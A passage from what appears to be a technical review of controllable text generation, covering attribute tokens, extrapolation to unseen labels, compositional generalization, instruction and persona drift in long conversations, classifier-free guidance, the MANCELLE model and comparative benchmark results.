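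| Task | Labels only | Resampling | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Review summaries | 76.5 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Advertisements | 68.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |

Discarding the mismatches removed 38% of the new headlines. Without this step, accuracy on headlines fell to 73%, below that of the original model. For the other two tasks, the same kind of classifier was used to choose which examples to keep and to grade the results, which may exaggerate the gain. When people judged the advertisements, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, about half the gain measured with the classifier.

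FAST also assumes that every label suits every input, which is true of headline length but not of every intent in the review summaries. One intent is to describe the authors' rebuttal, and if there was no rebuttal, a model that follows the label has to invent one.

Chatbots show a similar weakness. In *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023) trained a Chinese chatbot with tokens for gender style, emotion and questions. When the requested emotion matched the real reply, the chatbot expressed it 77.5% of the time. The rate fell to 43.4% when they requested each of eight emotions in turn for 100 conversations.

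The comparison is imperfect because some emotions are much more common than others in the original test set. An uncontrolled model already matched the real reply's emotion 46% of the time. But in a more balanced sample, human judges found the requested emotion in 82% of replies when the request matched the real reply, so the uneven mix of emotions probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Two methods that used trained classifiers for weighted decoding did better in this test, at 61.9% and 65.4%. The first often produced illogical or repetitive replies, and people rated its replies 2.27 out of 4 for making sense, compared with 3.00 for the tokens. The second, which Zhang and colleagues designed, scored 2.82. Some of the requests also didn't fit the conversation. Few people would express happiness in reply to bad news, so a chatbot that ignores such a request may give the better answer.

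### Numbers outside the training range

A label such as length has a natural order, so a user may want to request a value that never occurred in training. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, trained models on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then requested lengths from 21 to 30. They joined the requested length to the decoder's input at every step in four different encodings:

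- a separate learned vector for each length
- a fixed pattern of sine waves with different frequencies
- the number itself
- the same number repeated to fill a longer vector

The table shows how often the output had exactly the requested length, with the root-mean-square error in tokens in brackets.

| Encoding | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | 10.0% (14.0) | 11.1% (13.3) |
| Sine waves | 8.9% (6.3) | 13.3% (8.5) |
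| Number | 93.3% (0.3) | 62.2% (0.7) |
| Repeated number | 100.0% (0.0) | 7.8% (5.8) |

Learned vectors were bound to fail, because training never adjusted the vector for 25 and it stayed random. Plain numbers worked well partly because the decoder also received the current length of its output, much like the countdown in the headline experiments by Kikuchi and colleagues. If c is the requested length and l the current one, the first layer can learn to compute

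W_c c − W_c l = W_c (c − l)

The length signal depends only on how many tokens are left, so a request for 27 tokens has the same effect after seven tokens as a request for 20 has at the start. The model therefore doesn't need to learn anything new. This makes the success of plain numbers weak evidence about signals that stay constant for the whole output.

Results were worse for sentiment, where the decoder had no running count. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained on reviews with two to five stars, then requested one-star reviews. With learned vectors, a classifier gave one star to only 1% of the LSTM's reviews. The mean squared error was 15.7 out of a maximum of 16, so the classifier must have given nearly all of them five stars. The untrained one-star vector apparently happened to act like a request for five stars. With repeated numbers instead of learned vectors, the classifier gave one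 star to 35% of the LSTM's reviews and 36% of the transformer's. These figures are rough because the classifier was right about only 65% of real reviews.

Very negative reviews may also require words that the model has rarely or never seen in training. *Semantic Fusion with Fuzzy-Membership Features for Controllable Language Modelling* (2025) addresses this by describing each word with graded features, such as how positive it is. In a test with simple generated sentences, the model trained without half of the adjectives. It chose adjectives it had not seen in 62% of cases when asked for positive wording and 43% when asked for negative wording. Choosing at random among all suitable adjectives would give about 50%, so the model used the new words almost as readily as the familiar ones.

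In one experiment with image generators, plain numbers also generalized better than sentences. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) compared giving an object's rotation as a number with describing it in a sentence that a frozen text encoder turned into a vector. Both worked equally well for angles in the training data. For angles outside the training range, accuracy was 68.0% with the number and 8.4% with the sentence. For missing angles within the range, it was 100% with the number and 60.9% with the sentence. These results come from a single training run, and a large language model that has seen many numbers in text might do better.

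Results are also harder to check outside the training range. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (2023) warns that a scorer trained on the same limited data can be wrong about outputs that go beyond it. A high score for a "more positive than ever" review may therefore reflect the scorer's error rather than a more positive review. Still, *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (2021) reports that a model designed to go beyond its training data generated texts and protein sequences with stronger attributes than any in that data.

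### Can a user request a higher score than any in the data?

Decision Transformer, the model that chooses actions to match a requested return, raises the same problem for scores. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved when such a request succeeds. The gap between the requested return and the average return that the model achieves is at most

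ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The largest chance that an action has an unusual result is ε, and α is the probability that the requested return occurs in the data from the same starting point. The theorem assumes that the data is unlimited and that the requested return decreases by each reward the model receives.

With ten steps and ε = 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04 if half of the recordings reached the requested return, but about 1 if only one in a hundred did. If none did, α is zero and the formula gives no guarantee at all. The reason is visible in the distribution that the model learns, which follows from Bayes' rule, as it did for SteerLM's levels:

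P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) · P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

For a return that never occurs, the last term is zero and the fraction is undefined. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of reweighting for several scores at once, so the same limit applies. When someone requests an unseen score, the model's behavior depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

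Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that a model can learn something about high returns from low ones if its structure is simple enough. They tested this with a point that moves across a plane towards a goal, using recordings of random walks. The models did well when the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, since even poor attempts then showed which direction was better. They did poorly when only the goal gave a reward. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, they never reached a positive return.

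Requesting the highest return can also make a model favour a lucky action over a reliable one. Suppose one action always earns 0.99, while another earns 1 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever earns 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always chooses it and earns 0.01 on average. In scored chat data, the scorer's mistakes can have the same effect as luck, because some responses get the highest score only by mistake.

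These models also can't generally combine the good start of one recording with the good end of another, even with unlimited data. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately can do this, which gives them an advantage when no single recording is good throughout.

### New combinations of familiar attributes

When Ficler and Goldberg withheld one combination of attributes from training, their model still produced it fairly well. Zhong, Li and colleagues tested harder cases in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024). They used four sets of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense, and withheld a single combination, half of them, or as many as possible while keeping each attribute value in the training data at least once. When they withheld half, they split the combinations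 so that the pairs of attributes in training differed as much as possible from those in the test.

The table shows average attribute accuracy in percent, first for combinations in the training data and then for withheld ones. The two large language models received no training, only five examples in the prompt.

| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | Most withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute tokens (CTRL) | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
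| Learned prefixes, trained together | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Attributes learned separately (Distribution-Lens) | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| LLaMA-2, prompted | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

Attribute tokens lost four points when one combination of attributes was missing from the training data and twelve when most were missing. Confounding explains much of this pattern. If hotels appear only in negative reviews, the data doesn't show which words belong to the label "hotel" and which to "negative". A request for a positive hotel review can then fail because the model partly associates "hotel" with negativity. When only one combination is missing, other reviews still show which words belong to each label.

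The measured loss therefore depends heavily on which combinations are withheld. When Zhong and colleagues withheld a random half of the combinations on one dataset, attribute tokens lost almost no accuracy, but with their deliberately difficult split, accuracy fell by about 6%. The averages also overstate how often a user gets every attribute they asked for, because they score each attribute separately. If three attributes are each correct 70% of the time, independently of one another, only 34% of texts have all three right.

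Zhong and colleagues tried to improve accuracy on new combinations by changing how the model is trained. The model takes a trial step on one batch of examples, and they measure its loss on a second batch that combines the same attributes differently. The actual update then lowers the loss on both batches. This improved accuracy on withheld combinations in 94.4% of cases, but by at most 3.64 points and often by less than one. The method can't be used when most combinations are missing from the training data, because there are then no examples for the second batch.

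A newer method learns to combine behaviours in a separate step. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) first learns one input vector for each behaviour, without changing the language model. It then freezes these vectors and trains a single extra token that means "and". This token also worked for combinations it was not trained on, and even for behaviours it had never joined before. The improvement was greater in larger models. However, the training used only behaviours that a program can check, so it remains open whether an "and" token would work as well for attributes such as criticism or a professional tone.

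## Why does text drift away from its label, and what holds it?

Text drifts away from its label mainly because a single control token gets a smaller share of the attention as the text grows, and because the words already written act as evidence about how the text should continue. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 point mostly to the influence of the earlier words. Repeating the signal slows the drift without stopping it. In translation, training on examples in which the label contradicts what the text suggests worked much better, raising the share of translations in the requested language from 36% to 86%.

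### Attention thins out

By the attention formula, a control token whose score is 2 higher than every other token's gets 42% of the attention when there are 10 other tokens, 7% when there are 100 and 0.7% when there are 1,000. To keep 42% with 1,000 other tokens, its score would have to be 6.6 higher than theirs.

This toy model has only one attention head, gives all other tokens the same score, and keeps the control token's score fixed however long the text gets. In real models, training can raise the control token's score wherever the attribute matters.

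Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked the share of one LLaMA2-7B head's attention that went to the *system prompt*, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. Over 12 conversations, this share dropped sharply each time the other speaker took a turn, but stayed almost level while the model wrote its own reply. The toy model instead predicts a smooth decline with every new token, regardless of who wrote it.

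In their explanation, the vectors of the model's own words point in roughly the same directions as those of the prompt, while another speaker's words add new directions. They proved for a simplified network that generated tokens stay within the narrow cone of directions that the prompt occupies. For the other speaker, they assumed random vectors, which fill the whole space once there are about four times as many tokens as dimensions. In LLaMA2-70B that would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times as many as the model can read at once, so the proof illustrates the idea more than it explains what happens in a short chat.

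### The text as evidence against the label

Suppose that a label was right for 95% of the training examples, so the odds are 19 to 1 that a text labelled "formal" really is formal. The text then contains five tokens that are each twice as likely in informal writing. By Bayes' rule, each of them halves the odds:

19 × (1/2)⁵ = 19/32 ≈ 0.59

This is a probability of 37%. An ideal model would now predict that the text continues informally, although the label hasn't changed.

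The calculation assumes that the five tokens are independent pieces of evidence and that nothing else in the text favours either style. It also depends heavily on how accurate the labels were. If they were right 99% of the time, it would take seven such tokens to make informal text more likely. If they were always right, no amount of contrary text would be enough. Noisy labels therefore slow down learning and also teach the model to override the label when the text contradicts it.

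A model without labels has to infer from the preceding text alone what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences that resemble Reddit posts can be enough to make it write like Reddit from then on.

If thinning attention causes the drift, any long text should weaken the label, regardless of content. If the text instead acts as evidence, text that fits the label should strengthen it, and text that contradicts the label can override it within a single sentence.

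### Translations in the wrong language

The language token that Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2016 also worked for some language pairs that were missing from the training data. Zhang, Williams and colleagues found in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020) that it often fails on a larger scale. They trained one model on about 55 million sentence pairs covering 100 languages, each pairing English with another language, then had it translate directly between six of the non-English languages, including French and German.

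Only 36% of these translations were in the requested language. When the token specified German, the model copied one French sentence unchanged. It turned another into "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal."

| Method | Requested language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Language token | 36.0% | 4.0 |
| Two steps through English, with separate models | 84.9% | 13.0 |
| Language token, after training on artificial pairs | 86.1% | 10.1 |
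| The same with a larger model and language-specific layers | 87.7% | 14.1 |

About 85% may be close to the highest score possible on this test. A separate model trained only on German is unlikely to write anything else, so many of the remaining errors probably come from the program that identified the language.

Thinning is an unlikely cause here, because a single sentence is short. The training data explains the errors better. Every French sentence in it came with an English translation, so a French source was strong evidence for English output. Half of all examples also had English as the target. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found that 77% of the wrong-language translations in a similar model were in English. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that all but 1.1% of such errors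 were in English or the source language.

One word in the wrong language also makes another more likely. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) points out that during training, the decoder always receives preceding words in the correct language. It isn't trained to return to German after a slip into English. Checking the language of candidate translations as the model generates them can catch such slips early. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* reports that this reduced the wrong-language rate on the dataset by Zhang and colleagues from 66% to 25%.

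The token's position matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) treats a target-language token in the encoder's input as a stronger baseline than one in the decoder's. *LCS* (2024) notes that researchers still didn't know why the rate of wrong-language output varies so much with the token's placement.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the training data instead:

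1. Take a training pair, such as an English sentence and its German translation.
2. Have the current model translate the German sentence into a randomly chosen language, such as French.
3. Train the model to translate this French sentence back into the original German one, with the token for German in front.

The German sentence is real, although the French one may be poor. After this training, French sources appear with many target languages, and only the token shows which one to write. The method needed just a few thousand training steps, but it lowered scores by roughly half a BLEU point on language pairs that include English. Like FAST, which generated short headlines for articles that usually had long ones, it adds combinations in which the label conflicts with the input.

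### Chats that lose their instructions

Most measurements of drift in long texts test instructions written in ordinary words. These measurements are the closest available evidence on attribute tokens, since instructions and tokens both usually come at the start and stay the same. But a token that developers used throughout training might lose less of its influence as the text gets longer.

Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the last message it had received with a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and gradually began to follow the other copy's.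 Thinning could explain why the model followed its own prompt less, but not why it picked up an instruction that it had never received and could only infer from the other copy's messages.

Newer models drift too, though the tests aren't directly comparable. *SEQUOR* (2026) gave models a single constraint in the first turn and checked whether every later reply followed it. Compliance fell steadily over 50 turns. The best model was a version of Gemini, and its compliance fell by up to 12% in three of the test's settings, including this one, the simplest.

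*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) asked models to develop ideas within a constraint while the user pressed them to go further. After each turn, the models could still state the constraint correctly when asked. Yet Gemini Flash-Lite had clearly broken it in 42% of conversations after the first turn, 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21%. Flash-Lite's jump between the first and second turns seems too sudden to come from attention gradually weakening. But the recall test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because asking about the constraint can draw attention back to it.

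In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, models' compliance with an instruction stayed level or improved as the recordings got longer. The models received a fixed history in which all the earlier replies already obeyed the instruction. This result is what we would expect if earlier replies serve as evidence, whereas thinning should have lowered compliance.

### Separating length from content

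Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, made the most direct comparison. They studied the cautious assistant persona that developers train into chat models, so no control signal was involved. At 12 points in a programming session of 1,242 user turns, they copied the conversation so far and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might answer that it has no preferences in a new chat, but name Python after hours of debugging. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

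An automatic judge rated how closely each answer matched the usual assistant style, on a scale from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, scores for the real session and the filler differed by at least 0.3 points. The difference was present at the first measurement and didn't keep growing. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. This suggests that the kind of content matters more than the length.

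The size of the effect is much less certain. Across 57 sessions, the main judge found an average difference of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but the averages from five judges differed in direction. Counts of phrases such as "as an AI" and "I prefer", which don't rely on a judge, support the finding that the style changes. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

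Some conversations may also cause more drift than others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who identified a direction in the hidden states along which models move away from the assistant persona. Models moved furthest when the conversation turned to the model itself or when the user was vulnerable.

Sometimes text drifts because the label is no longer in the prompt. According to *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), several agent programs dropped the system prompt when a user resumed a saved session. The conversation still contained traces of the persona, but whether the model kept to it depended on what came next.

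### Repeating the signal

Repeating the attribute token at regular intervals keeps the copies' combined share of the attention constant as the text gets longer.

Repeating the label shouldn't help as much against contrary evidence. If all copies agreed in training, a second copy adds no information, and a perfect predictor would still give the label odds of 19 to 1. A new label for each segment does add evidence, as with the sentence labels of Korbak and colleagues, each of which described the sentence that followed.

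Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day for 28 turns. Every four turns, four judges rated 18 symptoms in the most recent part of the conversation.

| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences referring back to the persona | 22–27% |
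| The full persona description | 35–38% |
| New instructions on the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

None of the reminders eliminated the drift. Waiting until the ratings had changed worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

The last row probably overstates how much better specific instructions are. Another language model wrote those instructions from a table comparing the current ratings with the first ones, and the same kind of rating then measured the drift. The student model therefore received corrections for exactly the 18 items on the test. The result still fits the idea of new evidence, because the instructions contained information that the original persona description didn't.

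A reminder can also work for reasons unrelated to the persona. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model how an assistant should behave and showed an example of the required output format. The exchange restored the usual style in nearly all models. But in tests on other strict output formats, a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

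Li and colleagues compared repeating the system prompt with *split-softmax*, which directly raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared the methods at settings that lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about the same amount. Split-softmax worked better in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones, but repetition used up much of the space for the conversation.

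Giving an instruction more attention could strengthen it no matter what had weakened it, so the success of split-softmax doesn't prove that thinning attention caused the drift.

### Supplying the vector at every step

A control vector at the decoder's input doesn't compete for attention, so a longer text can't dilute it. But its effect stays the same size while contrary evidence can accumulate. In log odds, a label that was right 95% of the time is worth 2.9 and five contrary tokens are worth 3.5, so those tokens would outweigh even a vector that adds 2.9 at every step.

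Zhang and colleagues tested something similar. They gave each target language its own scaling factors and constants in every layer, and its own matrix between the encoder and the decoder, so the changes affected every position in the sentence. The share of translations in the requested language rose from 32% to 45%, a far smaller gain than the artificial sentence pairs achieved. Once the model had trained on those pairs, the language-specific layers added only 1.5 percentage points.

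### Guidance

Guidance exaggerates the effect of the control signal while the model writes. At each step, the model computes its scores twice, with and without the signal, and combines them:

logits = ℓ_∅ + γ(ℓ_c − ℓ_∅)

Logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities. ℓ_∅ is the logits without the signal, and ℓ_c is the logits with it. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary generation with the signal, and higher values increase the signal's effect.

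In the sentence where a child talks to her brother, "Sie" scored 1.0 and "du" 5.0 without a signal. The request for formal German raised "Sie" to 3.0, which gave it a probability of 12%. With γ = 1.5, the score of "Sie" becomes 1.0 + 1.5 × 2.0 = 4.0 and its probability 27%. With γ = 3, the score is 7.0 and the probability 88%.

Guidance enlarges the difference between the two sets of scores, so it has little effect if they are nearly the same after a long text. This may be why guidance worked very well in the first round of Li and colleagues' chats but lost much of its effect later.

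Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used γ = 1.5 with the models they had pretrained on web addresses, topics and quality scores. They applied the same guidance to an ordinary model, which simply received the label as text. Each cell shows GPT-4o's average rating of the continuations without a label and then with guidance:

| Prompts and label | Model trained with labels | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Health, web address | 8.2 → 8.7 | 8.0 → 8.1 |
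| Health, topic and format | 8.0 → 9.1 | 7.8 → 7.7 |
| Health, quality score | 8.2 → 8.7 | 8.4 → 8.1 |
| History, web address | 5.7 → 6.7 | 4.9 → 6.5 |
| History, topic and format | 5.4 → 7.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| History, quality score | 5.4 → 6.5 | 5.5 → 7.0 |

For health, only the models trained with labels clearly benefited. For history, the ordinary model improved more with two of the three labels, so guidance doesn't always require conditional training. The researchers chose γ = 1.5 because it did well in this judge's ratings, which may make the gains look larger than they would be elsewhere. Each continuation had only 64 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether guidance can hold an attribute over several pages.

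Guidance runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the computation. The resulting probabilities also no longer represent what the model learned from its data, so Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi couldn't use their usual multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of the answers.

Too much guidance makes the text absurd. In one example, a model given the label for a fashion blog was asked why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 1, the output explained that the assassins feared for their power, then turned to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, the reason given was Caesar's taste in makeup, and at γ = 4, it was that he had worn too much jewelry.

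### MANCELLE, a separate channel for the signal

Castillo and colleagues tried to solve the problem in pretraining. Their model, MANCELLE, has an encoder that receives only the control signal and a decoder that attends to the encoder and writes the text. Because the encoder never receives the text, the prompt can't alter the vectors that represent the signal. It could alter them if the signal came after the prompt in a single sequence.

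The signal describes each segment of text with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks another model's hidden states into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers started with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3. They kept those that another language model judged consistent and meaningful, grouped similar ones, and chose 844 groups that together covered the training text well. During training, the encoder received up to 48 features present in the coming segment and up to 48 absent from it.

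Even with a one-way channel, the decoder can still rely on the text more than the signal. Two parts of the training counteract this. The features come from the segment that the decoder is predicting, so they are much more reliable than a label that is right 95% of the time. The researchers also *spliced* the documents, cutting them at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffling what came next, so that an article on tax law might continue with a passage on birds. At these points the earlier text is misleading, and only the signal helps the decoder predict what follows.

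Splicing itself made a modest difference. In an experiment with a smaller model, it increased the strength of steering by 12% without affecting fluency.

When MANCELLE generates text, the next segment doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts that segment's features and uses them as the signal. To steer it, a user replaces some or all of the predicted features with those of a desired concept, which can come from example texts or a one-sentence description. The model renews the signal with every segment.

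### How well does it steer?

The larger version has 3 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on AxBench, where a judge gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the requested concept, addressing the user's question, and being fluent. They also added input that opposed the request and measured how much of the concept score remained.

| Model and method | Concept | Question | Fluency | Share kept |
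|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |
| MANCELLE, one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a written concept | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow feature levels | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5, prompt only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3, prompt only | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 19% |

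The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an older model of similar size, on most of the same conversations. The prompt included the concept for both fine-tuned versions. Activation steering brought Pythia's concept score to 1.11, but its fluency fell to 0.03, so the text was barely readable.

Unsteered replies already scored about 0.3 for the concept, because some contained it by chance. A share of 19 or 26% therefore means almost no steering was left in the two models steered only by a prompt.

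Pythia fine-tuned on written concepts is the most serious competitor to MANCELLE, since it steered more strongly and wrote slightly more fluent text. After losing 15% of its score, it would still be at about 1.4, compared with about 1.2 for MANCELLE. MANCELLE had a clearer advantage in two other versions of the test. In one, it lost 2 of 37 requested concepts, while the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia lost 21 of 47 and 11 of 33. In the other, it kept 81% of its score, while the Pythia models kept 33% and 36%. MANCELLE's protection also covers only the input. Someone who can change the model's internal states can weaken its steering about as much as that of other models.

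Strong steering can distort the answer here too. When a user asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and the requested concept was loans and mortgages, MANCELLE classified the beef among "high-risk, high-frequency trading assets". Descriptions in words also work badly for negation, as a request to avoid a concept made it more likely to appear.

These tests show how well the signal withstands contrary input. The replies had at most 128 tokens, so the tests don't show whether the signal would last through a long conversation.

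### The comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia and MANCELLE differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a smaller MANCELLE with 412 million parameters and an ordinary decoder with 399 million, using the same source documents and training recipe for both.

| Model and method | Concept | Question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, features from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
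| Ordinary model, activation steering | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary model, LoRA for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary model, prompt only | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

MANCELLE steered much more strongly than any method that left the ordinary model's text readable, but opposing input weakened steering by a similar proportion in both.

The comparison leaves out the method that did best at 3 billion parameters, which was fine-tuning an ordinary model on labelled conversations. Its ordinary model never trained with a control signal. The experiment therefore supports conditional training, but doesn't show that a separate encoder is better than putting the same signal into the text.

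### What does it cost?

To label the training text, the researchers had to run every segment through much of Gemma 3. This took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and the labelled dataset filled 2.7 terabytes. The share was this low only because they trained on the same 54 billion tokens many times. For equally long training without repeated text, labelling would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

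General ability fell as well. ChatCORE averages several tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score:

| Model | ChatCORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, 3 billion parameters | 0.317 | 35.0% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion, fine-tuned | 0.338 | 38.6% |
| MANCELLE, 412 million | 0.154 | 20.8% |
| Ordinary model, 399 million | 0.221 | 30.0% |
| Ordinary model, 286 million | 0.213 | 29.0% |

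Castillo and colleagues attribute the small loss at 3 billion parameters to the repeated training data. That doesn't explain the larger loss in the small MANCELLE, because the ordinary models trained on nearly the same data for the same number of steps. A smaller decoder doesn't explain it either, because the 286-million-parameter model has the same decoder as the small MANCELLE and no encoder, yet did better.

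A likelier cause is that MANCELLE has to predict its own features when nobody supplies them. Higuchi and colleagues found the same weakness in their artificial languages, where models trained with labels often failed to infer the labels from a short text. Supplying the features of the correct answer raised the larger MANCELLE's ChatCORE score from 0.317 to 0.349, and an earlier version reached 0.630 with them. But these features partly reveal the answer, so the scores can't show how much MANCELLE would gain from predicting features more accurately.

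## How do vectors and tokens compare with instructions and other ways of steering?

For most attributes, asking in plain words is the easiest way to steer a current language model, and few other methods do better in tests. Activation steering can express an attribute more strongly than a prompt does, but it usually harms the rest of the answer more. It also works better than a prompt when a user tries to override the developers' instructions. Fixed labels are now used mainly as switches with a few settings, such as whether a model should reason before it answers.

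### Twelve systems in one test

Published accuracies are hard to compare. Three papers on controlling sentiment, for example, each used different prompts and a different classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2025) therefore reran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the results of three classifiers for each attribute (*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*).

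Six of the systems had published results on the same prompts. Compared with those results, five of the eight scores fell and three rose. Some of the changes were large. DExperts, a weighted-decoding system, dropped from 95.4% to 50.5% on sentiment, while CAT-PAW rose from 49.1% to 76.5% on topic.

The result for DExperts looks suspicious. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a system that ignored the request would score 50%. A system called Multi CTG scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on four topics and 12.5% on both together, which is almost exactly what chance would give. The control signal probably had no effect for either system in the new run, which may reflect the setup more than the methods.

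Scores also depend on the classifier. For sentiment, the three classifiers gave GeDi, which steers with a second model trained on control codes, 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. On real reviews, the strictest of the three recognised only 73% of the texts in one of the two classes, so some of GeDi's apparent errors may be the classifier's.

These are the average accuracies for topic:

| System | How it steers | Topic accuracy |
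|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | learned prefix | 84.3% |
| GeDi | second model adjusts the word scores | 84.0% |
| PPLM | classifier adjusts the word scores | 72.1% |
| CAT-PAW | weighted decoding | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | instruction | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | instruction with two examples | 51.1% |
| Falcon 40B | instruction | 45.9% |
| CTRL | attribute token | 40.6% |

In the table, a learned prefix does far better than an instruction, and an attribute token does worst, but the token's result may partly reflect a poor match between CTRL's codes and the topics tested. The four topics were World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. CTRL's codes date from its training in 2019 and include none for World. For Sports, it received the code for Fitness. A classifier trained on sports news could count a text about stretching exercises as a failure even if the text fits that code.

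PPLM and CAT-PAW had a matching topic only for Science and Technology. All the systems did best on that topic, so the averages for PPLM and CAT-PAW probably overstate their performance.

The test also favoured systems built around the same categories. The topics come from AG News, a collection of news articles used to train all three classifiers. The Prior CTG team trained one of the three. A language model that receives only the word "World" has no indication that the label means international news. Sentiment labels need no such explanation, and on sentiment Llama 2 with a plain instruction reached 90.7%, close to Prior CTG's 92.6%.

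Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models, but the two general-purpose models they tested date from 2023, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to current ones. The specialised systems were clearly smaller. On the topic task, Prior CTG needed 6.6 gigabytes of memory and 0.3 seconds per text, while Llama 2 needed 138 gigabytes and 1.9 seconds.

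They also did better with strict requirements. In another test, each text had to contain four given keywords. C BART, which builds text by inserting and replacing words, included all four every time. Llama 2 included at least one in 90% of its texts but all four in only 28%.

### Two attributes at once

When a request names two attributes, the average of their accuracies overstates how often a text has both, as it did in the tests by Zhong and colleagues. If S and T are the two accuracies in percent, the share of texts with both attributes is at least S + T − 100 and at most the smaller of S and T. Where it falls in that range depends on how often the two kinds of error occur in the same texts. If the errors are independent, the share is S × T / 100.

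Lorandi and Belz reported all of these numbers except the product:

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Product | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.8% | 48.4% |

The last two columns nearly agree, so the errors were close to independent. These systems satisfied the whole request only about half the time, although their average success rates were about three in four.

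Prior CTG's topic accuracy was about 20 points lower when it also controlled a second attribute. The second attribute therefore weakened control of topic as well as adding another way to fail.

### When is a text fluent?

Fluency is no easier to measure. The usual measure is perplexity under some other language model, but this penalises text for containing rare words, even when they fit. Lorandi and Belz compared it with SLOR, which corrects for how common the words are:

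SLOR = (ln p(S) − ln u(S)) / |S|

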